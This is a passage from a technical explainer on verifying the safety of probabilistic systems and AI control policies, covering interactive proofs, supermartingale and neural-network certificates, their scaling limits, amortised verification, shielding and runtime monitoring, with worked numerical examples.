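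Suppose the prover had claimed that only two settings are unsafe. It would have had to send a different line in the first step, such as 2x₁. Two different lines meet in at most one point, here x₁ = 1, so almost any random choice leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. In the last step the verifier calculates the true value and discovers the error. Real protocols use arithmetic modulo a large prime. With 300 valves, a prime near 10^18 and a straight line in every round, the verifier would accept a false claim with probability at most 3 × 10^−16.

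The verifier needs 300 short rounds, but a prover that computes the sum directly must add 2^300 values in the first round. Couillard and colleagues argue that interactive proofs have seen little practical use because the usual provers enumerate every case in this way. Their own prover uses decision diagrams, and its running time is proportional to the time needed to solve the problem with diagrams alone. It also keeps the polynomials simple when the condition is intricate. In their tests, the verifier's running time was negligible and the chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most 10^−10. Repeating the check k times reduces this bound to 10^(−10k).

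Their tool counts the solutions of logical formulas and doesn't handle MDPs. Decision diagrams also compress the failure probabilities of dissimilar machines badly, so they might not help a prover much with the machine site. In principle, though, interactive proofs cover every succinct Markov chain, and every succinct MDP with a polynomial horizon, because these problems are in PSPACE. They can't cover succinct MDPs without a time limit unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME.

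### Cryptographic delegation

Cryptographic delegation extends the idea to any calculation the prover can finish, and it can work without back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The prover runs the calculation, records every step, and encodes the record so that a single false step would corrupt a large part of the encoding. It then publishes a short fingerprint of the encoded record. A fixed public rule uses the fingerprint to select a few entries, which the prover reveals. The verifier checks that these entries are consistent with each other and match the fingerprint. The verifier's work grows only slowly with the length of the calculation.

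This is consistent with the limit on short certificates, because false proofs exist but finding one would take more computing power than anyone is thought to have. The guarantee therefore depends on a cryptographic assumption, and someone who found a way to forge fingerprints could also forge proofs.

Delegation would suit a developer with a data centre and a regulator with a laptop. For the fifteen-machine site, the developer could do the calculation over 1.1 billion states, and the regulator could check the result without storing them. Because the developer must also produce a proof, it does more work than the calculation itself requires, often many times more. For a state-by-state calculation on the forty-machine site, the developer would still have to process 1.2 × 10^24 states before it could prove the result.

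### Supermartingale certificates

Formulas can also certify systems with infinitely many states. A supermartingale certificate is a function V of the state that meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- In every safe state, the expected value of V after the next step is at most its current value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V at the start. The proof is the same as for finite models, where assigning one number to each state is a special case of V. If the model has open choices, the third condition must hold for each one.

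Suppose a repair crew measures how many jobs it is behind schedule. Each hour, this number rises by one with probability 0.4 and falls by one with probability 0.6. Negative numbers mean that the crew is ahead, and there is no limit to how far ahead it can get. The site is unsafe if the crew is ever 10 jobs behind. The certificate is

V(x) = 1.5^(x − 10).

A step up multiplies V by 1.5 and a step down divides it by 1.5, so the expected next value is 0.4 × 1.5 × V(x) + 0.6 × V(x) / 1.5 = 0.6V(x) + 0.4V(x) = V(x). This one calculation covers infinitely many states. V is 1 at x = 10, so a crew that starts on schedule falls 10 jobs behind with probability at most 1.5^−10, or about 0.017.

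The bound is also exact. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) give the same formula for a gambler who is in debt to a casino and wins each coin toss with probability 0.4.

If the crew can't work ahead, then when it is on schedule it stays at 0 with probability 0.6 instead of moving to −1. The expected next value at 0 is then 0.4 × 1.5 × V(0) + 0.6 × V(0) = 1.2V(0), which is more than V(0), so the certificate fails.

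It should fail, because the crew is now certain to fall 10 jobs behind eventually. From any backlog between 0 and 9 jobs, ten hourly increases in a row are enough, and the probability of such a run is about one in 10,000. A new run can begin every ten hours, without limit, so one will eventually happen if the crew hasn't already fallen 10 jobs behind. This takes about 800 hours on average, so most short simulations would show nothing wrong.

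A time limit makes a useful bound possible again. The value rises only when the crew is at 0, and then by at most 0.2V(0) per hour, or about 0.0035. Adding 0.0035 to the value for each hour left gives a valid certificate, which bounds the probability over 20 hours at about 8.7%.

Certificates can also replace grids. For the dust filter, even a grid of 1,000 cells gave an upper bound slightly above the true 25%. If the filter holds x kilograms of dust in the evening, the formulas x/2 with one day left and 1/4 + x/2 with two days left form a valid certificate. For a clean filter with two days left, the certificate gives exactly 25%.

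### Whether a certificate always exists

Abate and Ichtchenko restate a known theorem that every true bound of this type has a certificate. The proof takes V(s) to be the true failure probability from s, but this function may have no formula that anyone could write down or check. The inequality is simple algebra in these examples, but for a complicated formula, proving the inequality in every state can itself be a hard problem.

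Abate and Ichtchenko extend the theorem to requirements about the order of events, for Markov chains with countably many states. In their example, the gambler tosses a fair coin while solvent and the unfavourable coin while in debt, and the requirement is that the gambler eventually stays in debt for ever. One certificate proves that a solvent gambler falls into debt with probability 1. A second proves that a gambler in debt becomes solvent again with probability at most 2/3. The chance of n recoveries is at most (2/3)^n, so with probability 1 the recoveries stop and the gambler stays in debt.

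The method breaks every LTL requirement into parts of this kind. If the requirement holds with probability 1, suitable certificates always exist. Otherwise, certificates exist for bounds as close to the true probability as the user likes. Earlier methods that used one number per state could fail even when the requirement held.

The usual way to find the function is to solve an optimisation problem with the conditions as constraints. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) report that this approach scales poorly to large or continuous state spaces. They propose using the value function from reinforcement learning, which gives the total reward a policy can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less.

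If the policy earns a reward of 1 at each step it spends in a target set, its value rises on average as it approaches the target. Subtracting this value from the largest possible total gives a function that falls on average, as a certificate requires. A separate check then confirms that the function meets the certificate's conditions. The theory covers continuous spaces, but only for requirements that hold with probability 1. Abate and colleagues calculated the value functions in their small grid-world experiments by solving equations, so they have not yet tested the method with learned value functions.

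## Neural networks trained as certificates

The usual methods for finding a certificate fix a simple form, such as a low-degree polynomial, and solve for its coefficients. They fail if no function of that form works, which may happen when the system is complicated. Researchers have begun to train neural networks as certificates instead, because a network with about 34,000 parameters can represent far more functions than a low-degree polynomial. But a network that satisfies the supermartingale conditions in every sampled state may still violate them elsewhere, so a separate program has to check the whole state space.

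### The learner-verifier loop

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, used this approach to prove that a system eventually settles in a target region. They train a network V that is never negative and whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount per step outside the region. Because V can't fall below zero, the system reaches the region with probability 1. The certificate also bounds the average time this takes. If V starts at 12 and its expected value falls by at least 0.1 per step, the system arrives within 120 steps on average. The proof of stability assumes that the system can't leave the region once it is inside. Lechner and colleagues found certificates for neural policies on two control tasks.

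In 2023, the same group extended the method to reach-avoid requirements, under which the system must reach a target before it enters any unsafe state. To prove that this happens with probability at least ρ, the network must meet three conditions:

- V is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where V is below 1/(1 − ρ), the expected next value is lower than the current one by at least ε.

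If ρ is 99%, V has to rise from at most 1 to at least 100 before the system becomes unsafe. A non-negative quantity that falls on average does this with probability at most 1/100. The steady average fall also rules out the system running forever without reaching the target. The guarantee applies only until the system reaches the target, so its later behaviour needs a separate proof.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, give the most detailed account of how well the method works. Their program starts from a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and then runs a loop:

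1. The learner trains V on sampled states, with a penalty for every violation of the conditions. It also adjusts the policy to make the conditions easier to satisfy.
2. The verifier divides the state space into cells and tries to prove the conditions in each cell.
3. If every cell passes, the program stops and returns the policy with its certificate.
4. If a cell fails only because it is too large, the verifier splits it and tries again.
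5. If V violates a condition at the centre of a cell, no splitting can help. The verifier adds the failed points to the training set, and the learner starts another round.

Because the learner changes the policy, the loop searches for a similar policy that it can prove safe, much as davidad's hypothesis proposes. It doesn't determine whether the original policy was safe. If time runs out, the user can't tell whether the policy is unsafe, no network of the chosen size works as a certificate, or training missed one that does.

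### Checking every state from a finite grid

The verifier needs an upper bound on the expected next value of V. Lechner and colleagues compute a formal bound because, as they point out, averaging over simulated steps gives only a statistical one. Badings and colleagues compute such a bound by dividing the possible values of the random disturbance into cells, bounding V over each cell, and weighting these bounds by the cells' probabilities.

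Suppose the disturbance w is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the next value of V is 3 + w. The true average is 3. Dividing the range of w into four equal cells and using the highest value in each gives an upper bound of 3.25. With 100 cells, the bound is 3.01. If the current value is 3.2, only the finer calculation can prove that V falls on average.

This covers only one state. To extend the result to the rest of the cell, the verifier uses a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Here it works like a maximum slope. A small change in the state affects the next state directly and also through the policy's action. If V, the world's transition rule and the policy have maximum slopes L_V, L_f and L_π, then the next value of V has a maximum slope of

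K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1).

With slopes of 40, 1.5 and 2, K is 180. Let τ be the greatest distance from the cell's centre to any point in it. The whole cell passes if the bound on the expected next value of V at the centre is less than the lowest value of V in the cell minus τK. Bound propagation, described earlier for neural policies, is used to compute this lowest value.

The formula also explains why a neural world model could make the check harder. The systems in these experiments follow short equations with small slopes. A large network used as the transition rule might have a much larger L_f, or the bound on its L_f might be far too high. In either case, every cell would have to be smaller.

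Suppose each variable ranges from 0 to 1, K is 10, and V falls by a margin of 0.05 everywhere. Every point must then lie within about 0.005 of a cell's centre. Badings and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in all the variables, so adding variables also means the cells must be narrower along each axis. The table shows how many cells are needed for this margin and for one ten times smaller.

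| State variables | Cells with a margin of 0.05 | Cells with a margin of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 4 million |
| 3 | 27 million | 27 billion |
| 4 | 26 billion | 260 trillion |
| 6 | 4.7 × 10^16 | 4.7 × 10^22 |
| 12 | 8.9 × 10^36 | 8.9 × 10^48 |

The number of disturbance combinations also grows exponentially with the number of disturbance variables. In most of their two-variable systems, Badings and colleagues divide each of two disturbance variables into 12 parts, which gives 144 combinations per cell of the state space. Dividing twelve disturbance variables the same way would give 8.9 trillion.

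### Logarithms and tighter slopes

When the required probability is close to 1, V must be very steep. In the pendulum system of Badings and colleagues, the nearest unsafe state is 0.3 units from the nearest initial state. If the required probability is 99.9999%, V must rise from at most 1 to at least a million over this distance, so its slope must exceed 3.3 million somewhere.

Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V. Its value only has to climb from 0 to the natural logarithm of a million, which is 13.8. For the pendulum, the smallest possible maximum slopes are as follows:

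| Required probability | Ordinary certificate | Logarithmic certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 330 | 15 |
| 99.99% | 33,330 | 31 |
| 99.9999% | 3.3 million | 46 |

The logarithm also changes what the verifier has to prove in each cell. The ordinary check subtracts a margin of τ times the steepest slope in every cell. That slope may occur only near the unsafe states, where V is huge, but the same margin applies near the start, where V is about 1. With logarithms, the margin becomes a percentage of the current value. If the logarithm of the next value changes by at most τK within a cell, the next value changes by a factor of at most e^(τK).

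In one example with a required probability of 99.99%, V is about 148 in some cell. If K is 20 for the logarithm and τ is 0.001, the new check passes if the expected next value at the centre is below 145.5, a fall of 2%. The ordinary check would require it to be below −51.6, which is impossible because V is never negative. For the ordinary check to have the same threshold of 145.5, the cells would have to be more than 60 times narrower, which means at least 3,600 times as many cells in two dimensions and 13 million times as many in four.

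The network still represents the same certificate, and the verifier still has to show that V itself, not its logarithm, falls on average. Using the logarithm makes the check less wasteful, but it can't make a bad certificate valid.

The other improvement is a better bound on the slope of a network. The exact maximum slope is too hard to compute for large networks, so verifiers use an upper bound. Take the small network

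max(0, 4a − b) + 2 · max(0, b − a).

The standard method bounds each layer separately. Raising a by 1 changes the two hidden neurons by up to 4 + 1 = 5 in total, and the output layer multiplies a change by up to 2, so the slope is at most 10. But the neuron that changes by up to 4 has an output weight of only 1. Multiplying each neuron's change by its own output weight gives a tighter bound of 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6.

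Badings and colleagues combine this with the fact that the ReLU function, max(0, x), is the average of x and |x|. In the x part, the effects of the two neurons partly cancel, leaving 4 − 2 = 2. Averaging 2 with the earlier bound of 6 gives 4, which is the exact maximum slope of this network. Reducing the bound from 10 to 4 allows cells 2.5 times as wide, so in two dimensions the verifier needs about a sixth as many.

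### What the experiments covered

Badings and colleagues tested seven control problems on a server with one graphics card. The policy and the certificate were separate networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, except for the drone, which used two hidden layers. They ran each problem with ten random seeds. Each run on a two- or three-dimensional problem had 30 minutes, and they counted a setting as solved if at least eight of the ten runs succeeded. The table shows the highest probability they proved and the average time. The last column gives the best result of their own implementation of the 2023 method.

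| System | State variables | Highest probability | Time | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 seconds | 99.9% in 699 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 seconds | Not solved |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds | 80% in 721 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds | 80% in 252 seconds |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 seconds | Not solved at 90% or above |
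| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 seconds | Not solved |
| Drone | 4 | 99.99% | Up to 90 minutes, in 5 of 10 runs | Not reported |

On the two-variable systems, raising the required probability from 80% to 99.9999% at most doubled the average time, which supports using logarithms. The time rose from 77 to 137 seconds on the pendulum and didn't rise on the linear system. With ordinary certificates, the time rose steeply with the required probability until the method failed.

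The high probabilities are less impressive because the disturbances are small. In the linear system, no disturbance can move either variable by more than 0.01 in one step, in a state space 3 units wide. A good policy may well fail far less often than once in a million attempts. Proving that it rarely fails is still useful, but the result doesn't show that the method can find a tight bound when failures are more common.

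Tighter slope bounds also helped. At 99.9999%, the triple integrator took 1,197 seconds with logarithms alone and 454 seconds with the tighter bounds added. The planar robot needed both techniques. Computing the bounds took 0.2 seconds the first time and a fraction of a millisecond in later calls. LipBaB, a program that keeps improving its bound until it reaches the exact slope, usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a tighter one.

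The method also worked with initial policies from four other reinforcement learning algorithms, but no single group of settings worked for every problem. On the linear system with the harder layout, the method found certificates in 163 seconds on average when it started from policies trained for 100,000 steps with the algorithm SAC. The same settings failed with policies trained for a million steps. Different settings solved both cases, in 236 and 316 seconds. Badings and colleagues suspect that long training for reward can make a policy harder to verify.

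Žikelić, Lechner and others have also tried to make long tasks manageable through compositional policy learning, which splits a task into reach-avoid stages and trains a policy and a certificate for each. If each of nine stages succeeds with probability at least 99% from anywhere in its initial region, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 91%. A stage may be easier to learn than the whole task, but its certificate has to cover every state variable that matters in that stage, so splitting a task over time doesn't by itself reduce the dimension of the grid.

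### Certificates for requirements about the order of events

Reach-avoid certificates can't express requirements such as "if alarms keep occurring forever, repairs also keep occurring forever". Research published in 2025 and 2026 covers these requirements, which are ω-regular properties. These are the properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise, and they include everything LTL can express. Abate's overview lists separate certificates for reaching a state, avoiding one, returning to a region infinitely often and eventually staying in it, along with a general rule for all ω-regular properties.

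The general rule breaks a requirement into pairs of regions, A and B, called Streett pairs. A run satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. In the example, A contains the states with an alarm and B those with a repair. Abate and colleagues state the conditions for a certificate W that proves this with probability 1:

- W is never negative, and the system never leaves the region where W is defined.
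- In states that belong to A but not to B, the expected value of W falls by at least ε.
- In states that belong to neither, the expected value of W doesn't rise.
- In states that belong to B, W may rise by any amount.

Suppose a crew completes the repair with probability 0.2 in each hour of an alarm. Let W be 5 during an alarm and 0 in the repair state. During an alarm, the expected value of W an hour later is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so W falls by 1 on average. After the repair, a new alarm may return W to 5, which the last condition allows. The probability that alarms continue forever without another repair is 0, because otherwise the expected value of W would eventually fall below zero, which is impossible since W is never negative.

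A requirement with several pairs needs a certificate for each one. The verifier must also include the automaton's state in the model and check the conditions for every combination of automaton state and cell that the system can reach. Badings and colleagues note that an earlier method for ω-regular certificates made restrictive assumptions to get a practical algorithm.

Using the value function from reinforcement learning as the certificate, as Abate and colleagues propose, would avoid a separate training procedure. Their theorem also shows how thin the margin may become. Suppose the system takes at most H steps on average to reach the states that earn a reward, and the value function discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. The theorem then guarantees that W falls by at least

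ε = (1 − γ) · γ^(H − 1)

in the states where it has to fall. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.0037 if H is 100, but only 0.00000044 if H is 1,000. W itself can be as large as 100. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the guaranteed fall for 1,000 steps to 0.00037, but W can then be as large as 1,000. The actual fall may be larger. If it is not, a small error in the learned values would be enough to make the check fail, and the cells would have to be extremely narrow.

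The grid-world experiments avoided this difficulty because Abate and colleagues calculated the values instead of learning them. They checked the certificates directly against the conditions and used PRISM only to confirm the probabilities independently.

### What the completeness theorem guarantees

A certificate method is complete if every system that meets its requirement has a certificate of the right type. Abate and Ichtchenko's *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) proves completeness for Streett pairs by adding two kinds of region to the argument.

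One of their examples becomes clearer with alarms and repairs. With probability 1/3 each, a site enters one of three patterns:

- Alarms and repairs alternate forever.
- One alarm occurs, and the site is then quiet forever.
- An alarm continues forever without a repair.

The requirement that repairs occur infinitely often whenever alarms do therefore holds with probability 2/3. To prove this, the verifier chooses a region I that excludes the endless-alarm state and a region J that contains the quiet state. The site stays in I forever with probability 2/3. In general, the probability of returning from J to an alarm must stay below some fixed number less than 1. From every state in I, the system must also, with probability 1, eventually reach a repair, enter J or leave I.

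If these conditions are met, the probability that a run satisfies the requirement is at least the probability that it stays in I. A run that stays in I and visits J infinitely often can have only finitely many alarms, because each visit to J is another chance that no alarm will ever occur again.

By the theorem, suitable regions always exist, even for continuous state spaces. The bound can come as close to the true probability as the user likes, and it is exact if the requirement holds with probability 1. However, Abate and Ichtchenko's supermartingale certificates are complete for every part of the argument only when the states are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A drone's positions and speeds are not countable, so the completeness result for certificates doesn't cover the systems that Badings and colleagues tested.

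The proof also doesn't show how to find the regions, because it defines them using probabilities that, if known, would make the certificate largely unnecessary. It defines J as the states outside A from which the true probability of returning to A is at most 1/2, and I through the true probability of meeting the requirement.

Even if a certificate exists, a network may not be able to represent it. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't reproduce a jump. It can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but it may need to be very large, and a certificate has to satisfy its inequalities exactly. In the dust filter example, the formula for a filter with two days left, 1/4 + x/2, equals the expected value on the next day, so the slightest error can break the inequality, and a check based on slopes would fail on any grid. A trainable certificate has to leave some margin, which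 usually means a looser bound.

Training can also miss a certificate that the network could represent. In the drone experiment, five of ten runs produced a policy with a valid certificate, so networks of that size can represent one, but the other five runs failed.

### Whether learning removes the cost of dimension

Abate argues that certificates could reduce state-space explosion because they don't require a finite abstraction of the system, but that finding the certificate then becomes the main practical difficulty. Certificates do reduce storage. On the six-dimensional grid described earlier, an interval MDP has up to 10^24 transitions, and the solver has to go through them repeatedly. With a certificate, the verifier can check each cell once and then discard it. Each check is independent of the others, so many processors can share the work.

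But the verifier still has to cover the whole space. Based on the settings that Badings and colleagues report, their initial grids had about 90,000 cells for the linear system, 420,000 for the three-variable systems and 1.3 million for the drone, even though they used coarser starting grids for the larger systems. With the drone's starting value of τ, the grid for a twelve-variable robot arm would have 10^24 cells if each variable had a range of 1.

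In the experiments, the check also took much of the time. A typical problem needed 3 to 10 rounds of checking at about 20 seconds each. A regulator who received the finished certificate would only have to repeat the last check, but the time for that check would also grow exponentially with the number of variables, so the network's parameter count is a poor guide to how long it would take. The regulator would also have to trust more code than when checking a list of numbers for a finite model, because the checker must bound the network's values and slopes, cover the space with cells and handle rounding errors.

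Badings and colleagues propose adaptive refinement to reduce this computation. Their verifier splits only the cells that fail, and the size of each cell's violation determines how finely it is split. For the drone, the starting grid had τ = 0.06. A uniform grid with τ = 0.01 would have 1.6 billion cells instead of 1.3 million, so refinement could reduce the number of cells by a factor of more than a thousand if only a few places need the finer grid. The experiments don't measure this reduction separately. If V falls by only a small margin in most of the space, the verifier will have to split most of the cells.

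Better slope bounds can also save more in higher dimensions, because they allow wider cells along every axis. But for the pendulum certificates at 99.9999%, the method's bound on V's maximum slope averaged 120, while LipBaB showed that the true average was at least 67. Even a perfect bound would therefore make the cells at most about 1.8 times as wide, reducing their number by a factor of at most about 3 in two dimensions or 10 in four.

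Bounding the change in V separately in each cell could achieve more, since most cells are far from where V is steepest. Badings and colleagues already use bound propagation for the current value of V, but not for the fall in its expected value. Extending it to the fall would also require simple upper and lower bounds on the system's equations, and they don't test this. They conclude that neither grids nor branch and bound scales well with the number of state variables. General solvers for logical and arithmetic constraints don't scale to large networks.

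Unknown parameters can increase the dimension further. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) adds the parameters to the state so that one certificate covers a family of models, although it uses polynomials instead of neural networks.

The forty-machine site shows why the form of the certificate matters more than its size. If every machine can either stay as it is or move to one other condition each day, a state has up to 2^40, or about a trillion, possible successors. For a general network, the verifier has to bound an average over all these successors for each of 1.2 × 10^24 states. If V is a sum of forty terms, one for each machine, its expected next value is the sum of forty averages, each over only two outcomes. If the machines also wear independently, the verifier can find the largest change in each term separately and add the results.

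A developer could train the network to have this form. But a sum of separate terms may be unable to describe how machines compete for repair crews, in which case no amount of training will produce a useful certificate. Adding terms for pairs or small groups of machines would let the network represent some of these interactions, but would make the check take longer.

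## Spreading the cost of verification over many checks

A developer who has verified one policy will soon have another to verify, and may also receive better estimates of the probabilities in the world model. Amortised verification means doing expensive work once so that many later checks are cheap. Suppose the one-off work costs C, a fresh check costs F, and a check that reuses the work costs c. The work pays for itself after

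C / (F − c)

checks. With C = 10,000 processor-hours, F = 100 and c = 1, each reuse saves 99 processor-hours, so the developer comes out ahead at the 102nd check.

The earlier work has to stay valid for that long. If revisions to the world model force the developer to redo it after every 50 checks, each check takes 201 processor-hours on average, about twice as many as a fresh one. Reuse also doesn't help if C is more processor time than anyone has, as with a state-by-state calculation on the forty-machine site.

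The term covers several distinct techniques:

| Technique | Work done once | Work left for each check | What ends the reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric model checking | Finding a formula for the failure probability | Putting numbers into the formula | A new kind of transition in the model |
| Parametric certificates | Finding a certificate for a range of models | Confirming that the model lies in the range | A parameter that leaves the range or changes during a run |
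| Safe-action sets | Finding the acceptable actions in each state | Confirming that a policy uses only these actions | A change in the world model or a stricter threshold |
| Incremental verification | Proving an earlier version safe | Rechecking what the change affects | A change larger than the proof's slack |
| Value functions as certificates | Training the policy | Checking the certificate's conditions | A change in the policy, the world model or the requirement |

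### One result for many models

Parametric model checking treats uncertain probabilities as symbols. Take the earlier machine that retires with probability 0.1 a day while it is working. Let r be its daily probability of degrading and q the daily probability that a degraded machine fails, with the crew restoring it otherwise. Solving the usual two equations with symbols instead of numbers shows that a working machine eventually fails with probability

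rq / (0.1 + rq).

For r = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the probability is 1/6, as before. It is at most 20% exactly when rq is at most 0.025, so checking another make of machine takes one multiplication. Junges and colleagues name PRISM, Storm, PARAM and PROPhESY as tools that search for suitable parameter values.

Checking a whole range of values takes more care. One of their examples imitates a six-sided die by flipping two biased coins, and requires a two to come up with probability above 15%. If x and y are the coins' probabilities of landing heads, the probability of a two is x(1 − x)(1 − y)/(1 − xy). Fair coins give 1/6, which meets the requirement. If x and y can each lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability can fall as low as 12.6%, at x = 0.4 and y = 0.6, so the requirement doesn't hold over the whole range.

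With many parameters, the formula can become too long to use. The probability that none of forty machines fails on a given day is (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q₄₀), which has about a trillion terms when multiplied out. Open choices are another obstacle because the worst scheduler may change with the parameter values. A formula can also be invalid when a probability is exactly zero. If the machine never retires, it eventually fails with probability 1 for any positive r and q, but with probability 0 if q is 0.

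For continuous states, Mallik and Žikelić's program looks for a single certificate that covers a whole box of parameter values. If it finds none, it splits the box and tries again. They tested it on three variants of a one-dimensional random walk, using a computer with 72 virtual cores. With the solver MathSAT5, settling 60% of the parameter range took between 46 and 77 seconds. Settling 87.5% took 154 and 177 seconds for two of the variants and exceeded the 15-minute limit for the third.

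The 177-second run made 530 solver calls, of which 65 produced a certificate. Another 62 reached their 25-second limit, using 1,550 seconds of solver time in total. Successful calls took at most 3.4 seconds on average. If a fresh check of a single parameter value takes about as long, the one-off run saves solver time only if it replaces more than 450 such checks.

Anyone who reuses a certificate should still run the check. In one published example, a quantity s starts between 2 and 3. Each step adds an action a between 0 and 0.6, an unknown constant u, and a random amount that averages −0.25. For u between −0.25 and −0.125, Mallik and Žikelić state that s stays at or below 90 with probability at least 10%, whatever the actions, and give the certificate

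V = 0.011s − u − 0.00002.

On average, V changes by 0.011(a + u − 0.25) per step. With a = 0.6 and u = −0.125, it rises by about 0.0025, so the certificate as printed does not prove the claim. The condition holds throughout the range only if a never exceeds 0.375. The mistake may be in the printed numbers rather than the method, but a trusted checker would have rejected those numbers.

The method also assumes that each parameter stays constant during a run. A failure rate that rises as the machine ages could invalidate the certificate even if it never leaves the certified range, because V changes whenever u does.

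### Actions that are safe for any policy

A developer can also do the expensive work before the policy exists. Suppose an AI system will choose the load on the machine from the certificate example, and a new setting, medium load, makes a degraded machine fail with probability 0.25 a day. A working machine may eventually fail with probability at most 20%. The developer tries a certificate with the values 0.2 for working and 0.4 for degraded. The working state passes, since 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.2. In the degraded state, the loads give:

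- Normal: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, which is acceptable.
- Medium: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is just acceptable.
- Heavy: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is too high.

Every policy that avoids heavy load on a degraded machine therefore meets the requirement.

The developer can query each new policy in every state to see whether it obeys this rule. It takes less computation to use a filter that replaces any unacceptable action with an acceptable one before the action reaches the machine, a technique called shielding. The filter needs one lookup per decision, however large the policy's neural network is, and it works for the next policy without further verification. If the certificate is a formula, the filter can compute the acceptable actions for the current state instead of storing a list for all 1.2 × 10^24 states of the forty-machine site.

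The filter needs the current state as input, so it can't protect a machine with an invisible crack unless the certificate accounts for such cracks. It also blocks some harmless behaviour. When the machine is degraded, a policy that randomly chooses heavy load on 10% of days and normal load otherwise has an average daily failure probability of 0.23. Under this policy, the machine eventually fails with probability 18.7%, which meets the requirement, but the filter would still block every use of heavy load.

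### Small changes to a verified system

Incremental verification starts from an old proof and rechecks only what a change could have broken. The earlier certificate for the machine assigned 0.4 to working and 0.7 to degraded. Suppose new data raise the failure probability under heavy load from 0.5 to 0.51. The inequality for heavy load then fails, because 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.4 = 0.706, which exceeds 0.7. Raising the value for degraded to 0.71 satisfies the inequality, but the program must then recheck every state that can lead to the degraded one. The working state still passes, at 0.391, so the 40% bound still holds.

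The repair was easy because the working state had some slack. If the certificate had contained the exact probabilities, the increase would have spread to the working state and raised the bound. A developer who expects changes may therefore prefer a looser certificate.

A small change to a succinct model can affect a large part of the explicit one. If the engineers replace machine 7 with a less reliable one, the change affects the quarter of all states in which machine 7 is working. Rechecking only those states takes a quarter of the work, but adding one machine to the site would cancel the saving. If the certificate is a formula, the same change may affect only one term. In the example of forty machines that each fail with probability at most 0.00001 a day, doubling that figure for one machine raises the daily bound from 0.0004 to 0.00041.

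Retraining a neural policy usually changes its actions slightly in almost every state. The old certificate remains valid if it has enough margin to cover these changes. If the new policy's action never differs from the old one by more than η, the expected next value of V changes by at most L_V · L_f · η, where L_V and L_f are the maximum slopes of the certificate and the transition rule. With the earlier slopes of 40 and 1.5, a margin of 0.05 covers differences of up to about 0.0008. Proving that two networks never differ by more than this is itself a neural network verification problem. If the proof fails, the developer can still run the full check on the old certificate with the new policy, which may avoid new rounds of training.

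### Using what training has already produced

Abate and colleagues propose using the value function from reinforcement learning as a certificate too. If that worked, the developer would only have to check it. But it has to be the value function for a particular reward, which may not be the one used in training.

Take the requirement that repairs keep occurring if alarms do. One of their two reward designs gives a reward for each repair and a penalty for each step with an alarm but no repair. It discounts the future only at those steps. The reward must be larger than the penalty by a factor of at least

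(1 / (1 − γ)) · (1 / γ^(H+1) − 1),

where γ is the discount factor and H bounds the average number of alarm steps before a repair. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 8.4 for H = 7, 176 for H = 100 and 2.3 million for H = 1,000. Few developers would train a policy with a reward that lopsided. They could instead calculate the required value function after training, which means evaluating the finished policy once more.

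A function that passes the check is a valid certificate, as always, even if nobody can confirm the assumptions of the theorem that suggested it. Abate and colleagues tested this approach on a grid of 400 cells in which a moving agent sometimes slips sideways. For each of eight requirements, they compared a policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. With exactly calculated values, the check accepted the certificates for all eight good policies and rejected those for the others.

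### Checking only the states that occur

A system visits only a tiny part of its state space, so an operator could check the certificate's conditions only in the current state as the system runs. For the drone in the previous section, a run of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 local checks, while the initial grid alone had 1.3 million cells.

Suppose the operator knows the world model. Before each action, a program calculates the expected next value of V. If that is higher than the current value, a backup controller takes over. Until then, V never rises on average, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state before the backup takes over is still at most the initial value of V. The developer only has to prove in advance that V is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and neither condition involves the system's dynamics.

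The operator gives up the guarantee for everything after the switch and doesn't know beforehand how often the switch will happen. If V is a poor certificate, the backup may take over in half of all runs. If the backup then fails in one out of ten of those runs, this adds five percentage points to the failure probability, whatever the value of V at the start.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which the monitor sees only the states and can't calculate the expected value. The purpose is to detect when the real system differs from the world model, not to reduce the computation needed for verification. In the paper's example, a robot moves 0.01 towards its target with probability 3/4 at each step and otherwise moves 0.01 away. The certificate is the distance to the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on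 average.

The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, at every step, bets part of it that the certificate is wrong. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4, so the average score is zero if the robot slips with probability 1/4. If the monitor bets a share λ of its money, the step multiplies that money by 1 + λ × score. As long as the certificate is valid, the money can't grow on average. The monitor raises an alarm when its money reaches 20 units, so, as with the scores in a confidence sequence, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

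An alarm doesn't mean the system will break its requirement. If a slope raises the robot's chance of slipping to 35%, the distance falls by only 0.003 per step. This violates the certificate, but the robot still reaches its target.

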